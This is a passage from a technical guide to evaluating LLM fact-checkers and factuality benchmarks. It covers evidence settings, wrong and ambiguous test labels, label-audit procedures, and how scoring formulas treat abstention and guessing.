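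The twelve settings combine four levels of evidence with three levels of context. The model receives no evidence, the deciding passage, a long extract from the page containing that passage, or short extracts from all the candidate pages. For context, it sees the claim alone, the claim with its reference date, or the claim with the date, the question and the full answer. Niwa and colleagues ran four open Japanese models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on the 1,738 verifiable claims. The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores in each setting.

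| Evidence | Models | Claim alone | With date | With date, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | 0.44–0.49 | 0.42–0.49 | 0.26–0.33 |
| None | Commercial | 0.55–0.60 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.54–0.59 |
| Deciding passage | Open | 0.69–0.75 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.33–0.37 |
| Deciding passage | Commercial | 0.75–0.77 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.71–0.75 |
| One page | Open | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.68 | 0.34–0.42 |
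| One page | Commercial | 0.70–0.72 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.71 |
| Several pages | Open | 0.46–0.62 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.32–0.39 |
| Several pages | Commercial | 0.70–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Given only the claim and the deciding passage, the six models score between 0.69 and 0.77. When they have to choose among pages, the range widens to between 0.46 and 0.71. Going from one page to several barely lowers the commercial models' scores, but it lowers the open models' scores by 0.05 to 0.11. A developer who tested only with the deciding passage could easily pick a model that performs badly on real search results.

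Real search would probably be harder still, because in the setting with several pages, the extract from the right page always includes the deciding passage. The scores for models given the deciding passage may also be too high. Annotators were instructed to record no passage for claims without enough information, which make up about a third of the total. Unless the models received other text for these claims, the missing passage would have revealed the label.

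Adding the question and answer had little effect on the commercial models but badly hurt all four open ones. With the deciding passage supplied, the open model LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims "supported" without the question and answer and 93% with them. The true share was 53%. The prompt had told it to judge only the claim and not to treat the answer as evidence. A fluent answer seems to make its claims look more believable to these small models. This is a problem for checkers that supply the whole answer to explain words like "he" or "it". It may be safer to use the answer to rewrite the claim, then withhold the answer from the verifier.

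Stating the date changed scores by at most 0.06, and the change was statistically significant for three of the six models. A tester should still supply the date, because the labels hold only for that date.

When given the claim and one page, all six models judged main claims less accurately than side details. The gaps ranged from 4 to 12 percentage points, though only three were statistically significant. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but judged 67.0% of main claims correctly, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. The overall figure mostly reflects side details, which outnumber main claims by about 2.5 to 1. GPT-5.1 would be the better choice for a user who mainly wants to know whether the answer to their question is right.

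The results are fairly limited in scope. The 1,913 claims come from only 85 questions, 24 of them about medicine and health, and only 70 main claims were refuted, so small differences between models shouldn't be used to rank them. The questions, language and approved sites are all specific to Japan, and the problems with added context may be specific to small models. The labels are valid for a fixed date, so they will gradually become outdated, and live searches will return newer pages. Some of the answers come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The benchmark also supplies the claims and the pages, so it doesn't test extraction or live search.

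### What to fix and what to vary

To test one setting at a time, a tester should hold the others constant, including the answers, model versions, reference date, approved and blocked sites, and number of searches. It also helps to store the retrieved pages and keep them in the same order, so that a second run differs only where the tester intended.

| Compare | With | To measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claims corrected by people | The checker's own claims | Errors from extraction |
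| No evidence | The deciding passage | What the verifier gains from reading |
| The deciding passage | Several stored pages | Errors in choosing evidence |
| Stored pages that include the deciding passage | The checker's own search | Errors from search |
| The claim alone | The claim with the question and answer | Bias from context |
| All sites | The same sites without fact-checkers | Help from published verdicts |

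The first comparison needs human labels on the details of the original answer as well as on ready-made claims. A false detail then counts as caught only if the checker both extracts and flags it. Every row should give separate scores for main claims and side details, and the test set needs enough false main claims to make those scores meaningful.

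## Finding wrong and disputed labels in the test set

The tests described so far treat human labels as correct, so any disagreement with a label counts as an error by the checker, even if the label is wrong.

In 2024, Google DeepMind compared the verdicts of its checker SAFE with crowd workers' labels on about 16,000 facts. The two agreed on 72%, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The researchers then looked at a sample of 100 disagreements and found SAFE right in 76, which they described as "superhuman" performance.

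The figures suggest that SAFE was more accurate than these crowd workers. If the sample is representative, SAFE alone was right on 21.3% of all facts (76% of the 28% in dispute) and the crowd alone was right on at most 6.7%, which puts SAFE about 15 points ahead. SAFE's overall accuracy is still unknown, because the sample includes none of the facts on which the two agreed. It would be 93% if all the shared verdicts were right, but 86% if a tenth of them were wrong.

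This is weak evidence that a checker beats people in general. The sample is about 2% of the disagreements, although the 95% interval of 67% to 83% still favours SAFE. The review itself is a bigger worry, because a reviewer who knows which verdict is SAFE's, or who reads the same search results, may tend to side with it. The people in the comparison were also crowd workers, and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". To support the claim about people in general, researchers would have to compare SAFE with professional fact-checkers who have enough time and the same sources.

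### How wrong labels cap and reorder scores

Suppose 10% of the labels in a true-or-false test set are wrong. A perfect checker would then score 90%. For a checker with true accuracy *a*, whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

where *e* is the share of wrong labels. The second term is the undeserved credit for misjudging a mislabelled claim. With e = 10%, a checker that is 95% accurate scores 86%, and one that is 85% accurate scores 78%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the order stays the same.

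Wrong labels can change the ranking of checkers when one checker makes the same mistakes as the annotators. In a test set of 100 claims with ten mislabelled, a checker that is wrong on exactly those ten scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%. A better checker that is right on 95 claims, including the ten mislabelled ones, scores 85%.

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal of this kind. Its system checks whether the page cited in an answer supports the claim attached to it. An automatic rule had labelled 2,468 citations as errors because the cited page wasn't on a list of pages containing the answer. Two people reviewed every citation whose label a tested checker disputed. They agreed that 450 were correct and disagreed on another 109, which left 1,909 counted as real errors.

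One tested checker read only the text that software had extracted from the page, while AtomCite also looked at the page image. Running on Gemini, the text-only checker flagged 99.7% of the real errors, but also 44% of the correct citations. AtomCite flagged 97.7% of the errors and 5.5% of the correct citations. Under the automatic labels, wrongly flagging a correct citation counted as a success. The published rates imply that, with those labels, the text-only checker would score about 89% and AtomCite 80%. With the corrected labels, they score 91% and 97%.

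### Using models to find suspicious labels

Rechecking every label by hand takes a long time, so Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used models to select labels for people to inspect. They drew on 14 datasets of labelled statements paired with documents, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact.

A model first removed statements that nobody could check out of context, about 42% of the examples. A further 3% went because they nearly copied the document. After balancing the labels and removing duplicates, Seo and colleagues had 1,749 examples, which they processed as follows:

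1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example. On 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three automatic judges, all running on GPT-4o-mini, assessed the dissenting model's reasoning. They checked that it covered the whole statement, that the verdict followed from it and that each step was sound. Only 344 examples passed all three judges.
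3. Five of the paper's authors shared the inspection, with two people reading each example and the model's reasoning. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.
4. If both people found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, the model had made an error. All other examples counted as ambiguous.

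Of the 344 examples, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous and 68 were model errors. At about four minutes per example, one person could read them in 23 hours, compared with 117 hours for the full set. The work was difficult even for people who knew the task well. The two readers initially agreed on only 52% of the examples, and the team rechecked 171 cases to rule out careless mistakes.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples left a set of 1,590 examples, called ClearFacts. The 159 ambiguous examples became a separate set, GrayFacts. The table gives macro-F1 for the six best of the nine ranked systems, with the rank in brackets.

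| System | Before cleaning | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth. Its exact rank is uncertain, because only half a point separates fourth from sixth and the standard error of each score is about one point. The change relative to o1 is more convincing, since MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead on the uncleaned data to 4.2 points behind on the cleaned data.

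Wrong and ambiguous labels together made up 16% of the examples. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets, which they had filtered and rebalanced. They also didn't inspect the other 1,405 examples.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

A label can be disputed even when nobody has made a mistake. Seo and colleagues sorted the GrayFacts examples by their main source of doubt and classed the remaining 2.5% as "other".

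| Kind | Share | Example | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it | Is it the same person? |
| Linguistic | 30% | The statement says a betting company apologised for a tweet. The document says it deleted the tweet and called it a joke, with "no offense" meant | Is that an apology? |
| Knowledge | 20% | The statement says the Araona language has the Spanish ñ. The document lists only the phonetic symbol ɲ | May the reader use outside knowledge that the two match? |
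| Numerical | 10% | The document says 1000.3 and the statement says 1000 | Is rounding acceptable? |

One example can belong to more than one kind. If a football report mentions "United" and the statement says "Red Devils", a reader has to know that "Red Devils" is Manchester United's nickname and work out which United the report means.

Verdicts on such examples depend on how strict the checker is. o1 labelled 87% of the contextually ambiguous statements as supported when its prompt had no worked examples, and 60% when it had nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85% of ClearFacts but only 69% of GrayFacts. Neither model was used to select the examples, so this gap is fairly good evidence that GrayFacts is less clear-cut.

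The scores on GrayFacts are harder to interpret. Measured against the original labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4, below the 13.5 of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because the source datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. The selection of examples may matter just as much, since GrayFacts includes only examples whose labels a strong model disagreed with. A model that reasons like the four that flagged these examples will score badly.

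### Specialists who missed planted errors

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how often expert labellers are wrong. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health to check AI-written research reports. The students had published in the relevant areas, wrote the research questions themselves and chose the reports they felt most confident checking.

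A quarter of the claims the students received were hidden tests with known answers. To make false claims, the researchers changed real sentences from the reports. In one case, they swapped two papers so that each finding was attributed to the wrong paper. In another, they changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. The true test claims were narrow statements with a citation that both a model and a person had checked. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

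Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Calling every claim unsupported would have scored at least 84%, because 120 of the claims were altered sentences. The specialists must have got at least 33 of those 120 wrong, so expertise and an incentive weren't enough to catch deliberate errors in long technical reports. The 60.8% doesn't measure how well they did on ordinary claims. About 73% of those were supported, so someone who tends to trust a report would do better on them.

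### Letting checkers dispute the labels

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues responded with a procedure called audit-then-score, in which a label can change if someone produces better evidence. The benchmark built this way, DeepFact-Bench, stores a written reason alongside each label. A new checker goes through these steps:

1. The checker judges every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence and reasoning.
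3. An auditor, such as a specialist, compares this reasoning with the reason on file and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes form a new version of the benchmark, and the checker receives its score on that version.

After the round of unaided labelling, the specialists audited three checkers in turn, without knowing how good each one was. The first was SmolAgents, a general search agent, running on GPT-4.1. The second was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to about 80% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% (130 of 143) after the third. Later rounds took less work because there was less to dispute. The number of claims needing a specialist's attention fell from 621 in the unaided round to 182 in the last audit, and the three audits together took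 about a third of the specialists' time.

When the specialists and the checker disagreed in the first audit, the checker was right and the specialist initially wrong in 40 cases, and the specialist switched to the right answer in 32 of them. In 23 cases the specialist was initially right and the checker wrong, and the specialist switched to the checker's answer in only four, so the specialists weren't simply copying the checker. Both were wrong in another 16 cases, and the audit corrected none of them.

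### Checker scores on DeepFact-Bench

The final test set has 621 claims from 15 reports. All the checkers in the table ran on GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher is another search agent, adapted here to check claims. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall. Together with the published precision, these figures imply that about 61% of the claims are labelled supported.

| Checker | Accuracy | Recall on supported claims | Recall on unsupported claims |
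|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | about 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 76% |

SAFE and FIRE are both less accurate than a program that calls every claim supported, which would score about 61%. SAFE catches slightly more unsupported claims than DeepFact-Eval, but rejects most of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher instead calls nearly every claim supported. Its accuracy is 13 points higher than SAFE's, but their balanced accuracy is almost the same, at around 60%.

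DeepFact-Eval's accuracy lead over GPT-Researcher is unlikely to be due to the choice of reports. When Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues resampled whole reports, the 95% interval for the lead was 7 to 23 points. But DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher. Checking ten related claims together cut DeepFact-Eval's cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered its accuracy to 76.3%.

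DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this comparison because it had proposed the label changes in the second and third audits, while the rival checkers in the table had no chance to dispute the labels. Those changes don't fully explain its lead, since no rival beat it on the hidden claims, whose answers were fixed in advance. But the changes may have somewhat inflated its lead on the other claims.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

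Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench. Its verdicts matched the labels on 164 claims, or 82%. They then relabelled the 36 disputed claims without seeing the original labels or the checker's verdicts, and this raised the checker's estimated accuracy to 93%.

Some of the original labels look wrong. For example, the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy is labeled false. Other cases are less clear. The claim that Lawson was first established in 1975 is true of the Japanese convenience-store company, but the brand began with an American dairy shop in 1939. The original label was "true", and the new one matches the checker's verdict instead.

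The size of the correction is also uncertain. An accuracy of 93% means that the checker was judged right in 22 of the 36 disputes, but the paper's appendix attributes 32 of the 36 to probable labelling problems. Both figures could be right if about ten of the disputed claims have no clear answer, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A similar review of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, raised the estimate from 84.6% to 94.7%. In 12 of the 29 disputes, the evidence supplied with the dataset didn't justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labelled true, but the cited study found only that common variants of the gene showed no convincing link. For the other 17, specialists compared the two sides' reasoning without knowing which was which. They could decide ten cases and favoured the original label in six. The estimate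 counts all 12 poorly supported labels in the checker's favour, and these account for most of the improvement.

Reviewing only disagreements can never lower a checker's score. The 164 Factcheck-Bench claims on which the checker and the label agreed were not reviewed, although both could be wrong. If both were wrong on eight of these claims, the checker's estimated score would drop from 93% to 89%.

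Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate new tests without a perfect reference. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that retesting only the patients on whom two tests disagree is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new system's result in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers reported this but did not use it to change any results.

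### Do models pull the labels towards their own judgements?

When people review only the labels that models disagree with, corrections can only move labels toward the models' verdicts. In ClearFacts, a label could change only if at least one of the four flagging models had disagreed with it. The readers also saw that model's argument, and their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but told them not to trust it fully. Examples labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while those labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. This could mean that the original annotators were too strict, or that the flagging models were too lenient.

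Later results give some reason to suspect that the labels are too lenient. Liu and colleagues tested newer models on ClearFacts in 2026. The best of them, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected about 172 of the 897 statements labelled supported but accepted only about 25 of the 693 labelled unsupported. They also examined 50 statements labelled supported that this model accepted but their own checker, TriQua, rejected. They traced 23 of these to flaws in the original statement or label, such as an exaggerated claim, and 20 to TriQua being too strict. They were judging their own checker, so this split may favour it. Seo and colleagues' method would still probably miss flawed cases like these, because a strong model agrees with the label.

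Seo and colleagues left the four flagging models out of the ranking so that no model could benefit directly from corrections it suggested. Related models may still make similar judgments, and OpenAI made o1 as well as two of the flagging models. It is reassuring that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which comes from a different company than any of the flagging models, ranked first both before and after the cleaning.

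Blind relabelling is a stronger safeguard. Qian and colleagues had two annotators review the cases disputed by AtomCite or by rival checkers. Each annotator got the cases in a different order and saw only the claim and an image of the cited page, with no labels or verdicts. They found the automatic label wrong in 73% of the 608 cases that AtomCite disputed, but in 2% of the 306 that only its rivals disputed. Since the annotators didn't know which checker had raised each dispute, favouritism probably doesn't explain the gap.

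DeepFact-Bench relies more on keeping records. Each version has a number and a list of changes, so researchers can state which version they used and rescore old verdicts on a newer one. The maintainers plan to let models do most of the auditing, which makes the objection more pressing. They will keep testing accuracy on the hidden claims, and specialists will review the labels again once more than 5% have changed. The hidden claims can reveal a general decline in label quality, but most contain planted errors, so they may not reveal gradual drift on subtler questions.

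None of these measures finds the errors that labels and checkers share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) ran into this limit on a different task. Annotators were responsible for 13 of GPT-4o's 31 apparent mistakes, but nobody had checked the cases in which model and annotators agreed. To estimate the errors in such cases, a tester has to relabel a random sample of them. The overall share of wrong labels is then

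e = (D × d + U × u) ÷ (D + U),

where *D* and *U* are the numbers of disputed and undisputed claims, and *d* and *u* are the shares of wrong labels among them.

Qian and colleagues checked 50 of their 1,554 undisputed labels and found none wrong, but the 95% interval for *u* still reaches 7.3%, or about 113 wrong labels. If a tester checked 300 and found none wrong, the upper limit would be about 1%. The people rechecking the claims should not see the labels or any checker's verdict, and the tester should mix disputed and undisputed claims so that they can't tell which are which.

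A tester who changes labels should keep the old ones and score every checker against both sets of labels. If the ranking changes, readers can look at the claims that caused the change and decide whether the corrections are convincing. Ambiguous claims are best scored separately, because a checker's result on them depends mainly on whether it interprets them as strictly as the annotators did.

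## Turning claim verdicts into a factuality score for a model

A checker returns one verdict per claim, so to rank models, a tester has to combine thousands of verdicts into a score for each model. The choice of formula can change the ranking, because some models write much more than others and some decline many more questions. None of the usual formulas corrects for the checker's mistakes.

### Factual precision and F1@K

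The simplest score for long answers is factual precision. For an answer with S supported claims out of n, it is

P = S ÷ n.

FActScore averages P over only the questions a model answers. A model can therefore raise its score by declining the questions it would answer least accurately, so the tester should also report the share of questions answered.

F1@K adds a recall term, because factual precision ignores what an answer leaves out. The score originated with SAFE, and VeriScore uses it too. K is the number of supported claims that the tester considers enough, and recall is full once an answer reaches it:

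R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if no claim has support.

Suppose two models answer the same question. Answer A makes 10 claims, of which 8 are supported, and answer B makes 50, of which 30 are supported.

| | Precision | Recall, K = 10 | F1@10 | Recall, K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Answer B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

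A scores higher at K = 10, and B scores higher at K = 20. When an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (n + K). A therefore scores 16 ÷ (10 + K) for any K of at least 8, while B stays at 0.75 until K passes 30. This puts A ahead up to K = 11 and B ahead from K = 12.

B also contains 20 unsupported claims, compared with two in A. Someone reading about drug doses would probably prefer A whatever the value of K, but F1@K has no separate penalty for the number of unsupported claims.

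The formula can reward adding doubtful claims. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, adding another raises its expected score if the chance that the new claim is supported is more than half the current score. At K = 20, A scores 0.53, so adding a claim with a 30% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once the answer has K supported claims, another claim helps only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share of existing claims that are supported.

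Testers often base K on the answers being scored. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to each type of question, so adding a few models whose answers contain many claims can raise K for all the others.

The tester also has to decide how to average over answers. If one model had written both A and B, the mean of their precisions would be 70%. Pooling the 60 claims would give 63%, because B has five times as many claims as A.

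F1@K counts any supported claim towards recall, even a trivial one. The rubrics for image questions in Cheng and colleagues' FACTS suite count only essential facts. One answer covered all four essential facts about a mural by Kay Rosen but described the artist's name as white text inside the mural, when it was black text below the mural. The automatic judge failed the answer because of this contradiction.

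The rubrics also show that models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test in 68% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 59%, while GPT-5 passed the coverage test in 60% and avoided contradictions in 65%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both tests in 47% of its answers and GPT-5 in 44%, a difference within the margin of error.

### When it pays a model to guess

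Short questions need no claim extraction. A grader compares the model's answer with a stored one and marks it correct, wrong or not attempted. Let C, W and U be the numbers of correct, wrong and unattempted answers, and N the total. Common scores differ in how they treat abstention, where the model declines to answer.

| Score | Formula | A guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is |
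|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C ÷ N | above zero |
| Attempted accuracy | C ÷ (C + W) | above the current attempted accuracy |
| F1 | 2C ÷ (2C + 2W + U) | above half the current F1 |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) ÷ N | above 50% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. It penalises an abstention about half as heavily as a wrong answer, because an abstention adds half as much to the denominator. Weaker models can gain from less certain guesses. For example, a model with an F1 of 0.20 gains from any guess with a better than 10% chance of being correct.

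The net score sets a fixed threshold for when guessing is worthwhile, but a tester can move it by changing the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses λ points and a correct one gains one point, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). A hospital that wanted answers only when the model was at least 75% sure could set λ at 3.

Cheng and colleagues' results on 2,104 questions answered from memory show how much the choice matters. The table's net scores are calculated from their published accuracy and abstention rates.

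| Model | Accuracy | Declined | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.0 | 54 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 57.6 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 59.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 31.4 | −34 |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 21.6 | −49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 24.2 | 0 |

o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-5, but GPT-5 declines more often and has the higher F1 and net score. GPT-5 mini changes position far more. Among the 15 models in the test, it is 14th by accuracy, 13th by F1 and 7th by net score. It knows few of the answers but usually declines when it doesn't, whereas o4-mini gives a wrong answer to more than two thirds of the questions.

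Which of these two small models is better depends on what happens after a wrong answer. o4-mini would win a pub quiz, but GPT-5 mini would do much less harm in a product that passes unanswered questions to a person.

### OpenFactCheck's questions for models

OpenFactCheck's LLMEval module combines several kinds of score. It uses FactQA, a set of 6,480 questions that Wang and colleagues assembled from seven datasets. A user downloads the questions, collects a model's answers, uploads them and receives a report by email.

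| Dataset | Questions | What they test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 3,369 | Recognising questions that nobody can answer | Accuracy; precision, recall and F1 on unanswerable questions |
| Snowball | 1,500 | Yes-or-no questions on primes, senators and connections in a graph | Accuracy, by exact match |
| FactScore-Bio | 683 | Writing biographies | Share of claims judged true |
| FreshQA | 600 | Facts that change quickly, and false premises | Accuracy, with GPT-4 as grader |
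| FELM-WK | 184 | World knowledge | Share of claims judged true |
| Factcheck-Bench | 94 | Open questions and false premises | Share of claims judged true |
| FacTool-QA | 50 | General knowledge | Share of claims judged true |

Three of these datasets are also in FactBench, but LLMEval uses only their questions. An automatic checker judges the new model's free-form answers.

Wang and colleagues tag every question with a domain, a topic and the type of error it is likely to cause. They distinguish three types:

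- In a knowledge error, the model lacks a fact or has learned a false one.
- In an over-commitment error, it accepts a false premise in the question or sticks to a mistake it has already made.
- In what they call a disability error, it cannot look up current information, such as today's price of gas in New York.

The tags are predictions made before the model answers, so LLMEval's breakdown by error type doesn't show why a particular answer went wrong. For example, FreshQA has only the third tag, although some of its questions contain false premises and could also cause over-commitment. The types also exclude faulty reasoning and irrelevant content, which Wang and colleagues left for later work.

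The standard for a correct answer also varies. On FreshQA, one false or outdated claim makes the whole answer wrong, while in a biography it lowers the score by only a few points.

### The 2024 results, and what their average would mean

Wang and colleagues tried LLMEval on GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. These models are long outdated, and the findings are useful mainly for showing how much results can differ between parts of a suite.

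| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball: primes | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Snowball: senators | 20.4% | 9.4% | 49.0% |
| Snowball: graph connections | 17.4% | 32.4% | 71.0% |
| Snowball: overall, as published | 14.5% | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| SelfAware: accuracy | 74.6% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| SelfAware: F1 on unanswerable questions | 42.0 | 41.2 | 33.2 |
| FreshQA | 28.3% | 29.7% | 39.5% |

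The overall Snowball figures don't quite match the rows above them. If each topic had the same number of questions, GPT-4's overall figure would be 40%, and no other weighting of the topics gives the overall figures for all three models.

Guessing between the two possible answers would get about half of the prime questions right, so ignorance alone can't explain GPT-4's score of 0.2%. It must have had a strong tendency to give the wrong answer. When GPT-4 went on to justify its answers to Snowball questions, it recognised 87% of its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that it usually had the knowledge but committed to an answer too early. Snowball's score therefore depends heavily on whether a model reasons before it answers.

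The published precision and recall imply that about 31% of the SelfAware questions are unanswerable, so a program that treated every question as answerable would be right about 69% of the time. All three models' accuracies are only four to six percentage points above that. GPT-4 recognised 22% of the unanswerable questions, fewer than either Llama model.

Wang and colleagues used FacTool with GPT-3.5 to check free-form answers on three of the four datasets, leaving out the biographies. It judged 89% to 94% of the claims true, which is surprisingly high for a checker that judged only 59% to 74% of the true claims correctly when tested against human labels. GPT-4 made the fewest false claims, but it also wrote less. Its answers to the FacTool-QA questions averaged 40 words, compared with nearly 130 for the Llama models. Factual precision does not account for this difference in length, and counting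 false claims favours shorter answers.

LLMEval reports these parts separately, but a reader may still want one number. If we take 90% as a round figure for each free-form dataset and leave out the biographies, GPT-4's results could give any of these averages:

| What gets equal weight | SelfAware score used | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Each of six datasets | Accuracy | 70% |
| Each question | Accuracy | 61% |
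| Each of four kinds of test (Snowball, SelfAware, FreshQA, free-form) | Accuracy | 59% |
| Each of four kinds of test | F1 | 49% |

None of these averages estimates how often GPT-4 was right in ordinary use, because users don't ask about prime numbers, unanswerable questions and general knowledge in these proportions. Weighting by question would also make SelfAware 58% of the score and the free-form answers, which are closest to ordinary use, 6%.

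Cost is probably one reason for this imbalance. Checking an answer by exact match costs almost nothing, whereas Wang and colleagues paid about $30 to check 100 free-form answers, even with the cheapest model.

Iqbal, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using a different metric for each dataset "may be debated", but say that fixing the questions and metrics still allows fairer comparisons between studies. This is a good argument for comparing two models on the same part, but not for adding the parts together, because someone would have to decide how much a trap question counts relative to a biography.

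### How four current suites score models

Test suites launched or revised since 2025 treat abstention differently. Google produced both FACTS and SimpleQA Verified, the latter based on an earlier OpenAI test. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of SimpleQA Verified, which it describes on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that the company Artificial Analysis runs. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began publishing results from its own benchmark in 2026.

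| Suite | What it asks | Who or what judges | How an abstention counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | Questions on images, from memory and with web search; long answers based on a supplied document | Language models | On short questions, the same as a wrong answer in the main score |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 short factual questions | A language model | Google's F1 penalises it less than a wrong answer; Epoch AI gives no credit and tells models to guess |
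| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions on 42 topics | Automatic grading | Zero points, while a wrong answer loses one |
| Full Fact | 22 questions, repeated every day | Full Fact's staff | Admitting uncertainty or limits is part of the transparency criterion |

The two Google suites and AA-Omniscience use deliberately difficult questions. For the FACTS memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. The original SimpleQA questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4. A model that gets a quarter of such questions wrong will usually get a much smaller share of everyday questions wrong.

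The FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on the four parts of the benchmark. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data competitions, runs the models and keeps some of the questions private so that developers can't train on them. In the web search part, every model uses the same search engine, so differences between search engines don't affect the ranking.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the suite in December 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro in first place at 68.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were almost level in second and third, but the average concealed large differences between them:

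| Model | Document | Images | Memory | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |

A developer building a search assistant would want GPT-5, which leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 14 points on the search part. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 7 points ahead when models answer from memory. The overall winner ranks third of these three when answering from supplied documents, though it is negligibly behind GPT-5.

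By March 2026, different companies led different parts. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.2 first on supplied documents with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on search with 85.6%, on memory with 78.9% and overall with 67.7%. This overall score is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's in December, so Kaggle had apparently rescored or removed the older model, and scores from the two dates may not be comparable.

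Google reports F1 for SimpleQA Verified, while Epoch AI reports plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret. Plain accuracy has a weakness if models differ in how readily they decline to answer. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, so its accuracy couldn't have exceeded 18% even if it could have answered more of them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

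On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began telling models, in a short instruction added to every question, that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and asking for their best guess. It chose the wording after trying nine instructions on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew the older scores.

The new scores are a fairer measure of how much models can recall. They don't measure whether a model would answer a user with "I don't know", because the instruction removes the reason to do so. To measure both, a tester would need to run the questions twice, with and without the instruction.

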